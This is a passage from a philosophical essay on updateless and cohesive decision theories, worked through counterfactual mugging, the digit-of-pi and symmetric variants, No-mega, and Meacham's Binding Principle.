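Dai soon found a problem that the first version couldn't solve, and published a correction in February 2010. In it, Omega tells Clara that it has just copied her and numbered the copies 1 and 2, and that she is number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. They get $10 each if their choices differ and nothing otherwise, and both care about their combined winnings.

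On the input "1", the first version of the theory must estimate what copy 2 will do if copy 1 chooses A. If it estimates that copy 2 will also choose A, then by symmetry copy 2 will choose B if copy 1 does, so both options are worth nothing. If it estimates that copy 2 will choose B, then by symmetry copy 2 will choose A if copy 1 chooses B, so both options are worth the same and the algorithm might as well return A. But copy 2 runs the same algorithm, so the same reasoning leads it to return A too, and the copies get nothing. One could write into the algorithm that copy 2 always chooses B, but then the programmer would be supplying the answer.

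The corrected version puts the input aside and first chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, or in other words a policy. Here there are four:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |

Two mappings tie for best, so the algorithm needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. That rule selects A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. Each copy carries out this calculation, arrives at the same mapping and then looks up its own number. They coordinate without either giving the other instructions, and they didn't need to agree on anything before the copying. What they do need is the same program, including the same preferences and the same rule for ties. (In Satan's Apple, such an algorithm would have no best mapping to look up.)

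The first version can also fail when there is no tie. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If the agent's prior makes it likely that it would have taken $10 in the other case, the first version takes $10. The corrected version compares whole policies and always takes $20.

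Tyrrell McAllister stated both versions precisely in a short note. For the corrected one, McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

with the sum running over every E. Here f is a mapping that gives an output for each possible input. E is a complete account of how all the world-programs might run, with one execution history for each program. M(f, E) is the probability that they would run in just that way if the algorithm used the mapping f, so for each f these probabilities sum to one. M stands for Dai's mathematical intuition. U(E) is the utility of the programs' running in that way, and EU(f) is therefore the expected utility of the mapping. The algorithm finds the mapping with the highest expected utility, f\*, and when it receives an input X it returns f\*(X), the output that f\* gives for X.

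The mugging can be modeled with two world-programs, one in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails, each with a weight of one half. Each E specifies how much money the agent ends up with in each program, and U(E) is the average of the two amounts. The coin's probabilities therefore enter through U, while M covers all other uncertainty. Suppose that Omega predicts correctly nine times in ten.

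| Final balance if heads | Final balance if tails | U(E) | M if f says "pay" | M if f says "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,100 | $0 | 5,050 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $100 | $0 | 50 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $10,100 | $100 | 5,100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $100 | $100 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |

Multiplying and adding gives 4,550 for the mapping that pays on tails and 600 for the mapping that refuses, so f\* is the mapping that pays. The algorithm uses its input only after it has selected f\*. If X is "tails", it returns f\*(tails), which is "pay". The news about the coin determines which entry of the mapping the algorithm reads, but doesn't affect which mapping is best.

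McAllister points out that an algorithm that stores f\* does not need to calculate expected utilities again. Storing f\* only saves work, though it may resemble a resolute agent's memory of her plan. If the algorithm lost f\*, it could repeat the calculation after receiving the input "tails" and get the same result, since nothing in the calculation depends on the input.

### What the algorithm works from

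The calculation needs a prior, a utility function and a way of estimating how the world-programs would run. The algorithm then needs an input to produce an act. Neither step requires a plan, a promise or an earlier self as a separate input. If Clara remembers resolving last year never to give Omega anything, that memory is part of X, and f\* may still map an X that includes it to "pay". A program switched on a second ago, with "tails" as its first input, would also pay. Its prior presumably comes from whoever wrote the code, but the program uses it in the present and doesn't have to depend on anyone's past opinion.

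In the comments under the 2009 post, Dai also considered a rule that does refer to an earlier agent: "do what my creator would want me to do". A program that follows this rule works out which output its creator, given unlimited time, would have chosen for each possible input, and returns the one for the input it has received. One reader suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory. In the mugging, the program's choice can depend on when Omega makes its prediction. Suppose the creator is a causal decision theorist. If Omega makes its prediction after the program is written, the creator would want the program to pay, since this leads Omega to predict that it will pay. If Omega made its prediction earlier, the creator could no longer influence it and would want the program to refuse. The updateless algorithm would pay in both cases if its prior and its estimates of how Omega's prediction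 relates to its output are the same in both.

The updateless theory's advice depends heavily on the prior. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If the prior gives a probability of more than about 33% to meeting No-mega and the rest to meeting Omega, the best policy is to refuse Omega. An updateless Clara with this prior would refuse even if Omega were standing in front of her and she knew she would never meet No-mega. Another reader thought it was obviously wrong to keep using an old prior after getting better information.

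Explanations of the theory often refer to an earlier self, although the formula does not include one. LessWrong describes the agent as making the decision it would have liked to commit to beforehand, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) says the theory only makes sense if "the earlier self can foresee all possible situations".

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a post from 2010, explains it without appealing to an earlier self. The post assumes that there is no objective present moment, that no self persists through time, that a person doesn't differ in principle from a functionally identical automaton, and that every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe. On this view, one can replace Omega's prediction in the heads branch with Clara herself, facing the same choice with the same information. She is then one player who acts in two places and has to make the same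 choice in both, so she should choose whatever gives the best result overall. These are large assumptions, and the last fits poorly with Nesov's stipulation that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of reality.

Someone who builds an agent before the coin toss needs none of this. A builder who receives whatever the agent earns can expect $4,950 more from an agent that pays than from one that refuses, which is enough reason to install Dai's algorithm. Bratman made the same allowance for the designer of an artificial planner. Clara, however, has to justify the act of paying, and she already knows that the coin landed tails when she considers it.

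## Counterfactual mugging as a test of whether an earlier self is needed

People who think Clara should pay Omega often appeal to what she would have planned before the toss. We can test whether a plan matters by changing her circumstances one at a time and comparing the updateless agent with two others. A plan-keeper carries out a plan she actually made, unless something she didn't foresee gives her a reason to change it. An updateful agent picks the best act given everything she now knows.

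In the original version, Clara existed before the toss but had never thought about such an arrangement. The plan-keeper therefore has no plan to carry out, so a norm of keeping to plans doesn't require her to pay. The updateless agent pays and the updateful agent refuses.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose Omega had described the arrangement the day before the toss, and Clara had assured it that she would pay. The plan-keeper now has to pay. She knew when she gave her word that the coin might land tails, so the news of tails doesn't release her, although it still would under Gauthier's narrower test. The updateful agent refuses unless she would lose more by breaking her word than by paying. If she had signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, she would pay, but only because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. The updateless agent pays, as she would have done without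 the promise.

Suppose Clara has no past. Omega tossed the coin and then created her as an adult who understands the arrangement. It would have created her in the same way on heads, and it predicted her behaviour from her design. Nobody who could have made a plan for her existed before the toss, so there is no plan for a norm of keeping to plans to apply to. Clara can still work out that the coin was fair and that the policy of paying was worth $4,950, which is enough for an updateless theory to recommend paying, although she would refuse if she were updateful.

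LessWrong contributors have discussed a more extreme case, in which Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on heads. Since people have only ever seen a blue sky, nobody would ever have expected, on her own evidence, to gain from committing to pay. Some people conclude that nobody should pay. An updateless agent still pays if her prior gives enough weight to a green sky.

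Clara has a more ordinary reason to pay if the game repeats. Suppose Omega will come back every week with a new coin, and on heads it pays only people who have paid every time their coin landed tails. Paying $100 today preserves an income that averages $4,950 a week, so the updateful agent pays too, without needing a plan or caring what would have happened on heads.

Her reason depends on how Omega decides whom to pay. Suppose Omega instead makes a separate prediction for each visit, and everyone knows which visit will be the last. An updateful agent will refuse to pay on the last visit and Omega will foresee this, so nothing she does on the second-to-last visit can earn her anything later. She therefore refuses on that visit too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier visit.

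The remaining change replaces the coin with a digit of pi, so the other branch was never possible. The table lists the verdicts for all five versions.

| What is true of Clara's case | Norm of keeping to plans | Updateless theory | Updateful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| She promised to pay before the toss | Pay | Pay | Refuse, unless breaking the promise would cost her more than $100 |
| She existed before the toss but never considered the case | No requirement | Pay | Refuse |
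| The "coin" is a digit of pi | No requirement | Pay, if the prior treats the digit as uncertain | Refuse |
| She came into existence after the toss | No requirement | Pay, if the prior gives heads enough weight | Refuse |
| Omega will return and will look at her record | No requirement | Pay | Pay |

A norm of keeping to plans requires Clara to pay only if she promised to, and ordinary self-interest explains paying only if Omega will return. A defender of plans might try to extend the norm by recommending a general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. A Clara who had made this resolution would be in the same position as the Clara who promised, because her plan would cover Omega even if she had never heard of Omega. But the resolution gives no reason to pay to a Clara who never made it, or to one who came into existence a minute ago.

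Clara could act as though she had made the commitment, but the case for doing so is weaker than in Newcomb's problem. There, an agent who never committed herself can still take one box, and she will probably find a million dollars in it. If Clara acts as though she had committed herself, she loses $100.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks Clara for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid on an even digit.

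A coin, it seems, could have landed the other way, but this digit could not have been odd. Nesov thinks this difference shouldn't affect the decision. Until Clara calculates the digit, she is as unsure of it as she would be of a coin toss. Omega might also have asked about the next digit, which is 5, and we can think of Omega's choice of digit as the coin toss.

Omega's prediction is harder to define. If Omega uses the 10,001st digit, it has to work out what Clara would have done if an odd digit had been even. Nesov proposed finding the place in her decision procedure where the digit comes in, replacing "odd" with "even" there, and seeing what the altered procedure does. Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if 1 were even, so the result would depend on how Omega happens to work. But there is an objective answer to what Clara would do if somebody told her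 the digit was even. Omega can find it by running her decision procedure on that message, even if the message is false.

This solution runs into trouble if Clara can check the digit herself. As a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* noted, Omega then has to predict what she would do after verifying that an odd digit is even, when any competent verification would show that it is odd. Another suggestion in the discussion was for Omega to find the shortest proof that "the digit is even" implies that she pays and the shortest proof that it implies that she refuses, and go by the shorter of the two. But if the digit's true parity has a very short proof, she may be unable to ensure that the implication that she pays has a shorter one, and it is unclear why she should lose money for that.

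The post argues for paying even when the digit can be proved even. An AI that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a program that will meet Omega and will be able to calculate it. The AI collects whatever the program earns and has to decide only whether the program should pay if the digit is even. This amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so an AI that considers the two equally likely will accept. If the digit is even, the program must then pay, though by that time this fact may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

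This argument again relies on an earlier agent. The bet is attractive because the AI, unlike the program, doesn't know the digit. With an ordinary coin, Clara can recover the probability she needs by ignoring how it landed. With a digit she has calculated, she would also have to ignore some of her own arithmetic, and it isn't obvious how much. If her prior already includes every mathematical truth, it assigns zero probability to an odd digit, and an updateless Clara refuses to pay. One commenter thought the theory's assumptions fail here. They usually imply that an agent learns from an observation only where she is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, but she can learn from a calculation what the collection contains. The commenter concluded that the program probably shouldn't pay.

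The digit-of-pi case is therefore less convincing than the case of the newly created Clara as evidence that updateless choice needs no earlier self. It shows that paying doesn't require a plan, but the ignorance it relies on most naturally belongs to someone who hasn't yet calculated the digit.

### The symmetric mugging

In the original case, people who are disposed to pay do better on average but worse if the coin lands tails. Chris Leong and cousin_it, another LessWrong contributor, independently thought of a version in which such people do better whichever way the coin lands. Omega tells Clara how the coin landed and asks her for $100 either way. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes this version and a later revision.

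| Clara's policy | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900, and someone who never pays ends up with nothing. This comparison doesn't involve averaging over branches, so it seems to answer the objection that payers gain only where the coin landed differently.

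But if the coin has landed heads and we hold Omega's prediction about tails fixed, Clara does $100 better by refusing to pay, whatever Omega predicted. If it predicted that she would have paid on tails, she gets $10,000 by refusing now and $9,900 by paying. If it predicted that she would have refused, she loses nothing by refusing now and $100 by paying. Similarly, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem leaves an agent $1,000 better off whatever was predicted. A causal theorist will therefore refuse, and will say that Omega happens to reward people for a disposition to choose badly.

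An evidential theorist may pay without being updateless. Clara's choice on heads is evidence about what she would have done on tails, because the two situations are so alike. With $10,000 at stake, it is worth paying $100 if her paying makes it more likely, by more than one percentage point, that Omega predicted payment. She takes it as given throughout that the coin landed heads, and she pays for the sake of money she expects to receive. (One can weaken this reason by making the two situations less alike, for instance by having Omega ask for $200 on tails.)

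So a person can consistently pay in the symmetric case and refuse in the original one, where she will receive no money. The symmetric case counts against a narrower position, on which Clara considers only what is compatible with the coin having landed heads and treats her choice on tails as independent of her choice on heads. Anyone who holds this position will predictably end up with less money in the only branch she says matters.

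In Leong's revision, Omega asks Clara for $1 after one result. After the other, it does $1 million worth of damage to her if it predicted that she would have refused to pay. One reader replied that the other branch doesn't exist, so there is nothing to worry about. Another pointed out that Omega would have predicted this attitude and would do the damage in the branch that does exist. The new stakes make refusal look more foolish, but refusing still saves $1 once the prediction is fixed. The revision also replaces a reward with a threat, and some people think one should respond to rewards but not give in to threats, because giving in invites more of them. Leong responded by stipulating that nobody will ever find out, that Clara can't deter Omega, and that it won't do anything like this again.

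A side bet can make the original mugging resemble the symmetric one. Suppose Clara is disposed to pay, and before the toss she bets $5,050 on tails at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she gets $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet. If it lands tails, she wins the bet and pays Omega $100. Either way, she gains $4,950. But she has to place the bet before the toss, when she could simply promise to pay. The argument doesn't apply if Clara first hears about the coin after it has landed.

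### Is it circular to average over branches?

The usual argument for paying in the original case is that people who pay do better on average. Critics have called this circular. The question is whether Clara should take account of a branch she knows didn't happen. The average includes that branch, with a weight of one half, so anyone who appeals to the average already assumes that the branch counts.

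Defenders of paying reply that we are working out in advance how to deal with such cases. None of us has just lost Omega's toss, so from our standpoint both results are possible and paying is the better policy. They add that the possibility of heads is part of the problem. Without it, a stranger would be asking Clara for $100 for no reason, and everyone agrees that she may then refuse.

The critics can accept this as advice for people who might meet Omega someday, since a reader who resolves now to pay will already have a plan. But the original Clara had no opportunity to think ahead, and in her case heads is only something that might have happened and didn't. The critics want to know what reason she has to pay. They object that saying decision theory is by nature about thinking ahead settles the question by definition.

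Some defenders doubt that there could be an agent who had done no thinking ahead. To understand how reliable Omega is, they argue, she must have learned to reason from other cases or been built to reason well, and they see no principled difference between this preparation and planning. The critics answer that she may need experience to understand her situation without having to treat it as one of a series. Their answer seems right about planning, since Clara may know from years of learning that Omega is honest without having decided to pay it.

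The charge of circularity also applies to some arguments for refusing. Someone who says that refusing wins because it saves $100 is counting only the branch in which the coin landed tails, but the two sides disagree about whether to count only that branch. Each side therefore needs a separate argument for its way of counting.

### A being who rewards refusal

Whether an updateless agent pays Omega depends on the agent's prior. If Clara's prior gives equal weight to Omega and to No-mega, the being who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega, then an updateless Clara refuses to pay Omega.

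Clara still has to consider No-mega once she is talking to Omega. *Towards a New Decision Theory* lets the algorithm ignore a world-program if the program never gives the algorithm its present input and what happens there is also independent of its present output. No-mega's world meets the first condition, since Clara never meets Omega there. It fails the second because how much she receives depends on what she would have done if she had met Omega.

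One objection is that the same trick works against any answer to any puzzle about prediction, since one can invent a being who rewards the opposite answer, and another who rewards people for ignoring the first. If Clara has no more reason to expect one of these beings than another, their effects may cancel out. Another objection uses a prior that favours simpler worlds. A full description of No-mega must include both Omega's game and No-mega's interest in it. If describing that interest takes 100 more binary digits, a prior that halves a world's weight for each extra digit makes No-mega's world less probable than Omega's by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

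Both objections are about what the prior should contain. The usual verdict that Clara should pay depends on her setting aside how the coin landed but remembering that she is dealing with Omega. This makes the problem solvable, but the formula doesn't require her to stop there. If she also sets aside her meeting with Omega, she has to weigh every being who might have taken an interest in her choice.

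No-mega also shows that an updateless agent and a plan-keeper can disagree even when there is a plan. Suppose Clara promised to pay Omega, and her prior gives No-mega a probability of one half. The plan-keeper pays because she promised, whereas the updateless agent refuses. If the plan-keeping norm has an exception for plans that were mistaken from the start, it permits the plan-keeper to refuse but doesn't require it. An updateless theory can thus require Clara to pay when she has made no plan, and to refuse when she has planned to pay. Its verdicts depend on the prior, so loyalty to an actual plan can't justify them, and a defender of the theory needs another reason for Clara to act on probabilities that leave out what she knows.

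## Cohesive decision theory, 2010: doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham started from the older debate about self-binding and arrived at a theory much like Dai's. Under this theory, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do if she could have. One version depends only on her present attitudes, so it is a good test of whether a policy-level theory has to appeal to an earlier self.

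### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues defend Eve in Satan's Apple by arguing that she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. Meacham generalises this defence into the Binding Principle. If a theory of choice has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

The principle needs a restriction. Consider a rule that tells people to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they can't. It gives absurd advice only to people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it for that reason. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules of what he calls the standard form, whose recommendations depend only on the agent's current probabilities, current utilities and available acts.

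"Binding" could mean having extra options or having extra willpower. An agent with extra options can choose a whole course of action at any point and go straight to the outcome it would have led to. Ben had something like this when he could sign the contract in the desert. An agent with extra willpower has the same options as anybody else but always carries out her plans. Meacham argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean extra options, because they say that binding helps people who follow standard decision theory, and willpower wouldn't help them. If these people plan only what the theory recommends at each step, they reach the same outcome as they would without extra willpower. If they carry out a plan that the theory forbids at some step, they are no longer following the theory.

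The principle would excuse losses besides Eve's. In a case that Meacham takes from a later paper by Arntzenius, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten baseball games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A causal theorist ignores the announcement, since her bet has no influence on the game. She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead. An evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she has been told she will win and loses less if she has been told she will lose. She can expect to finish $7 behind.

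If she could have bound herself before hearing any announcements, she would have committed to betting on the Yankees. Under the Binding Principle, her losses therefore don't count against evidential theory. The principle helps causal theory less, because even a causal theorist who can bind herself takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made the prediction before she was born.

### The comparison with tossing a coin

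Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because it resembles a doubtful excuse that some philosophers have made for causal theory. In a case by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. Under causal theory, neither choice is stable. Once the man decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Death is there, so Damascus looks better, and vice versa. The excuse is that this problem disappears for people who can perform a mixed act, which means letting a chance device choose. If Death can't predict how a coin will land, a man who tosses one to decide has a 50% chance of surviving.

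Meacham answers that a man with such a coin faces a different problem from a man without one, and a theory's good results in one problem don't excuse its bad results in the other. Having the coin would be useful, but so would being omniscient, and nobody ignores a theory's bad results because they arise only for people who don't know everything. He thinks the same is true of binding. Saying that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself only means that she would have been fine in a different situation. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that adding binding acts to a problem produces a different problem.

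Meacham accepts the weaker claim that it would be unfair to blame any particular decision rule for a bad result if no rule could avoid it without binding. To show that this claim doesn't protect the standard theories, he needs a rule that keeps people like Eve out of trouble even if they can't bind themselves. Cohesive decision theory is his main example.

Someone might also accept both excuses. Schwarz discusses the same argument in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* and has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves. He has also defended the view that they need a capacity to randomize, so the comparison with coins doesn't trouble him.

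### Ranking strategies by initial credences

Cohesive theory ranks what Meacham calls comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy gives an available act for every decision problem the agent might face. He defines a decision problem by her credences (her probabilities) at the time, her utilities at the time and the acts open to her. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

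The sum runs over every way the world might be, w. The agent's initial utility for w is iu(w), and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she acts in accordance with CS. The colon can stand for different kinds of supposition. An evidential theorist reads it as ordinary conditional probability, while a causal theorist considers only what following the strategy would bring about. The agent finds a strategy with the highest value and performs the act it prescribes for her present decision problem.

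The evidential bettor's best strategy is to choose the Yankees whatever the predictor announces. Eve has no best strategy, but Meacham lets her choose one close enough to the upper limit, so she may stop after some large finite number of pieces. If she has planned to stop, Gauthier's and McClennen's theories require her to do so.

What the agent has learned still affects what she does. The walker with the umbrella, for instance, ranks strategies by the credences she had before the forecast, but what the best strategy requires her to do depends on how confident she now is that it will rain. In the mugging, the best strategy requires Clara to pay when she is certain that the coin landed tails, provided she initially regarded the coin as fair and Omega's prediction as depending on her strategy in the relevant sense.

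An agent can follow the theory without willpower, foresight, a plan or an earlier commitment. Greene considers this an improvement on McClennen. A resolute chooser who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are in front of her has made no resolution, so she takes both. Cohesive decision theory, by contrast, can require Ben to pay even if he was unconscious in the desert.

However, the theory also ignores the possibility that the agent will fail to follow the strategy. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 6, and an evening of drinking −20. If she is 80% sure that she would drink, going to the bar has an expected utility of −14, and a sophisticated chooser stays at home. Cohesive theory ranks strategies by how good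 it would be to follow them, and the best one is to go and not drink. According to the theory, she should therefore go to the bar, which Meacham admits is counterintuitive.

### Ann and Bob

Because the formula uses attitudes the agent once had, it can give different advice to people who are now exactly alike. Suppose Ann and Bob have each met an Omega that made Clara's offer. Each is now certain that the coin landed tails, and they share every present attitude, including their beliefs about what they used to believe. But Ann began with a probability of 0.5 for heads and Bob with a probability of 0.005. By Ann's initial credences, paying on tails is worth the usual $4,950, but by Bob's it is worth

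0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50

Under the theory, Ann should pay and Bob should refuse. Their present beliefs are the same, so neither can tell from those beliefs which advice applies. If they can't remember how they began, they may have no way to identify what the theory requires of them.

Meacham also gives a version that avoids this. It replaces the agent's initial utilities with her current ones, and her initial credences with her present expectation of what they might have been:

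CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(ic) · [Σ ic(w : CS) · u(w)]

Here cr(ic) is her current credence that her initial credences were ic, and u is her current utility function. For each set of credences she might have started with, she works out how good the strategy would be by those credences. She then averages the results, giving more weight to the sets she considers more likely.

If Ann and Bob each think it equally likely that they began with 0.5 or 0.005, paying is worth half of $4,950 plus half of −$49.50, or $2,450.25. Both should therefore pay.

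| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Actual initial probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Advice based on actual initial credences | Pay | Refuse |
| Advice if both consider the two starting points equally likely | Pay | Pay |
| Advice if both are sure they began with 0.005 | Refuse | Refuse |

The last row applies to Ann even though she is wrong about herself. With these two starting points, a person should pay as long as she gives more than about 1% probability to having begun with 0.5. What Ann and Bob believed in the past changes the advice only if it affects what they believe now. Since they have the same present attitudes and options, the second formula gives the same result for both. It is a rule of the standard form, yet it evaluates whole policies from a standpoint that doesn't assume tails.

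The revised formula also replaces initial utilities with current ones. Suppose someone at first cared about the happiness of all sentient beings and now cares only about money. Under the original formula he should still choose by his old values, whereas under the revised one he should choose by his current values alone.

However, the revised formula coordinates a person's choices over time only if her estimates of her starting point stay roughly the same. Suppose Ann is sure before the toss that she began with 0.5, and a misleading diary entry later convinces her that she began with 0.005. She will expect to pay but then refuse. Her estimates might also change for a better reason, such as becoming aware of possibilities she had never considered.

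### Which initial credences?

Meacham offers three ways to understand "initial credences". The most literal is the first set of credences the agent ever had, but he thinks it would be arbitrary to give these special authority over, say, her last ones. The case of the newly created Clara illustrates this. If she comes into existence already knowing that the coin landed tails, her first credences give no weight to heads, and the theory requires her to refuse. If she learns of the toss a minute later, it can require her to pay.

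Meacham considers a similar case, in which the agent's initial credences include the contents of one of Newcomb's boxes. An evidential theorist who can bind herself then takes both boxes. Meacham denies that people who take one box can criticize her for being poor, because she never expected taking one box to make her rich.

He prefers to understand initial credences as ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence. She may never have had them. On an objective view, the same ur-prior is correct for everyone, so Ann's and Bob's actual starting points no longer matter, even in the original formula. On a subjective view, different people can have different ur-priors. He also suggests using the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, which the agent need not have had either. This would make the theory a kind of ideal observer theory of prudence.

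Greene objects that ur-priors may give no verdict in Newcomb's problem under the causal version of the theory. Greene still prefers that version to the evidential one because of a medical case. In this case, Susan believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer but that a single condition tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking, and refraining wouldn't protect her, so Greene thinks she should smoke. Under the evidential version, refraining would count as good news about her health.

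Now suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction at noon on July 1, 2017. A causal theorist favours a strategy of taking one box only before noon, and an agent who sets aside all her evidence doesn't know what time it is. If p is her probability of being located before noon, then with a nearly perfect predictor the strategy of taking one box is better by

$1,000,000p − $1,000

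which is positive only if p is above 0.001. Greene doubts that there is any definite probability an agent with no evidence should give to this. Even if there is, the theory's advice will change with the date of the prediction, although people who take one box do equally well whatever the date.

Schwarz raises a different difficulty for cohesive theory and its relatives, in a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent has the usual choice of boxes, but the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but an agent who does so gets $1,001,000 if she would also take both in the original problem and only $1,000 if she would take one. Which disposition is better overall therefore depends on which problem a person is more likely to face, and Schwarz says that nobody can tell without more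 information about the world.

In cohesive decision theory, the right disposition depends on the agent's initial credences. If she is sure to meet exactly one of the two predictors, and both are infallible, she should be disposed to take one box in the original problem only if she gives that problem a probability above about 50.03%. One of Schwarz's readers replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons who do the reverse are rare. Whether this helps the theory depends on what the initial credences contain, just as Clara's choice depended on how much weight her prior gave to No-mega.

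### Coordination between people

Meacham thinks of his theory as a way to coordinate one person's acts at different times, and he sketches how it might coordinate different people as well. A global comprehensive strategy gives every possible agent a comprehensive strategy of her own. With oup for an objective ur-prior, its value is

GCoEU(GCS) = Σ cr(oup) · [Σ oup(w : GCS) · u(w)]

The agent averages over her uncertainty about which ur-prior is correct, finds the best global strategy, and does her part in it. Dai's two numbered copies could use this rule to coordinate if they break ties the same way.

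But the formula uses the utilities of whoever is deciding, and people with different aims will rank global strategies differently. The best global strategy for Gauthier's retiring farmer is that his neighbour helps him and he does nothing in return, so his part is to do nothing. The neighbour's best strategy has the roles reversed, and each harvests alone. The rule makes people cooperate only if they already want compatible things. It gives a person no special tie to her later selves, so if her values change, the revised formula coordinates her with those selves no better than the global one coordinates the two farmers.

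### Cohesive and updateless theories

Meacham already argued against the Binding Principle in a draft dated May 20, 2009, two months after Nesov posted the mugging and three months before Dai posted the updateless theory. He cites neither of them in the published version. Meacham introduced cohesive theory mainly as a counterexample and discussed its independent interest in a footnote, which may be why few philosophers took it up.

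Years later, in an online discussion of why academic philosophers had shown so little interest in updateless theories, one participant described cohesive decision theory as basically the original updateless theory. Dai only partly agreed, arguing that Meacham's theory lacks the idea of the agent as an algorithm and is closer to updateless versions of evidential and causal decision theory.

The difference affects some verdicts. Suppose Omega predicted Clara's behaviour before she was born by running a program that computes the same decisions as she does. On the causal version of cohesive theory, if her initial credences already place her after the prediction, her strategy has no effect on it, so she should refuse to pay. On the evidential version, she should pay if her strategy is good enough evidence of what Omega predicted. Dai's algorithm also pays, but because Omega's prediction follows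 logically from the algorithm's output, not because its act is evidence of the prediction.

Later theories kept both parts. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents functional decision theory as a generalization of Dai's theory and lists Meacham and Gauthier among those who had proposed related ideas. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes the original definition of functional decision theory as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality. Cohesive decision theory is updateless too, but leaves the reader to choose between evidence and ordinary causation.

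### A present rule and a present reason

Meacham's revised formula shows that a policy-level rule doesn't have to mention an agent's actual past, but this doesn't settle whether Ann has a reason to follow the rule. Suppose a rule told her to do whatever she now thinks her grandmother would have advised. That rule would also depend only on her present beliefs and give the same advice to anyone who shares them. But this wouldn't give Ann a reason to defer to her grandmother. She would need to think her grandmother wise, or want to please her. Similarly, her present estimate of what she once believed about a coin gives her a reason only if what she once believed matters.

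Several people put a similar complaint to Meacham, asking why an agent should choose by her initial credences when she has current ones. He replies that the complaint begs the question if it assumes that the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected utility by her current credences, since that is the standard theory. If "reasonable" means what cohesive theory recommends, the agent is already doing what is reasonable according to her current credences. If they are asking why they should believe cohesive theory, he answers that they should believe it to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice.

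Meacham is right that the standard theory needs a defence as much as his own does. But intuition supports Ben paying the driver who saved his life much more strongly than it supports Clara paying Omega. Meacham himself considers it a drawback of the evidential version that it recommends taking only the first of two transparent boxes, whatever the agent sees in them. Even if the theory gives the best advice overall, Clara can raise Smart's objection to rule-worship and ask why she should follow the theory when she can see that breaking it would save her $100.

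If Clara had really bound herself, she would have no decision to make when the time came. As Schwarz observes, she would have turned her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. A follower of cohesive decision theory, however, is free to keep her money and has to decide to hand it over. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* argues that a later self decides only her own act and ought to choose what is best from her own perspective. If she and her earlier self do worse between them, neither had full control over the result. Someone who holds this view can accept that the revised formula uses only present attitudes and still refuse to pay.

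Greene proposes judging decision theories by how well their users do on average under ideal conditions. This standard doesn't appeal to the authority of an earlier self either, but in Clara's case it relies on the same average over branches that critics of paying consider circular.

Ur-priors may give her a better reason, because they can describe how she weighs evidence now. If her current credences ought to be what her ur-prior supports given her evidence, then she already relies on the ur-prior whenever she forms a belief, whatever she thought in the past. But she relies on it together with her evidence, and that doesn't by itself give her a reason to rank strategies by the ur-prior alone, as cohesive theory requires.

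## Time-slice rationality and what it says about plans, 2013 to 2016

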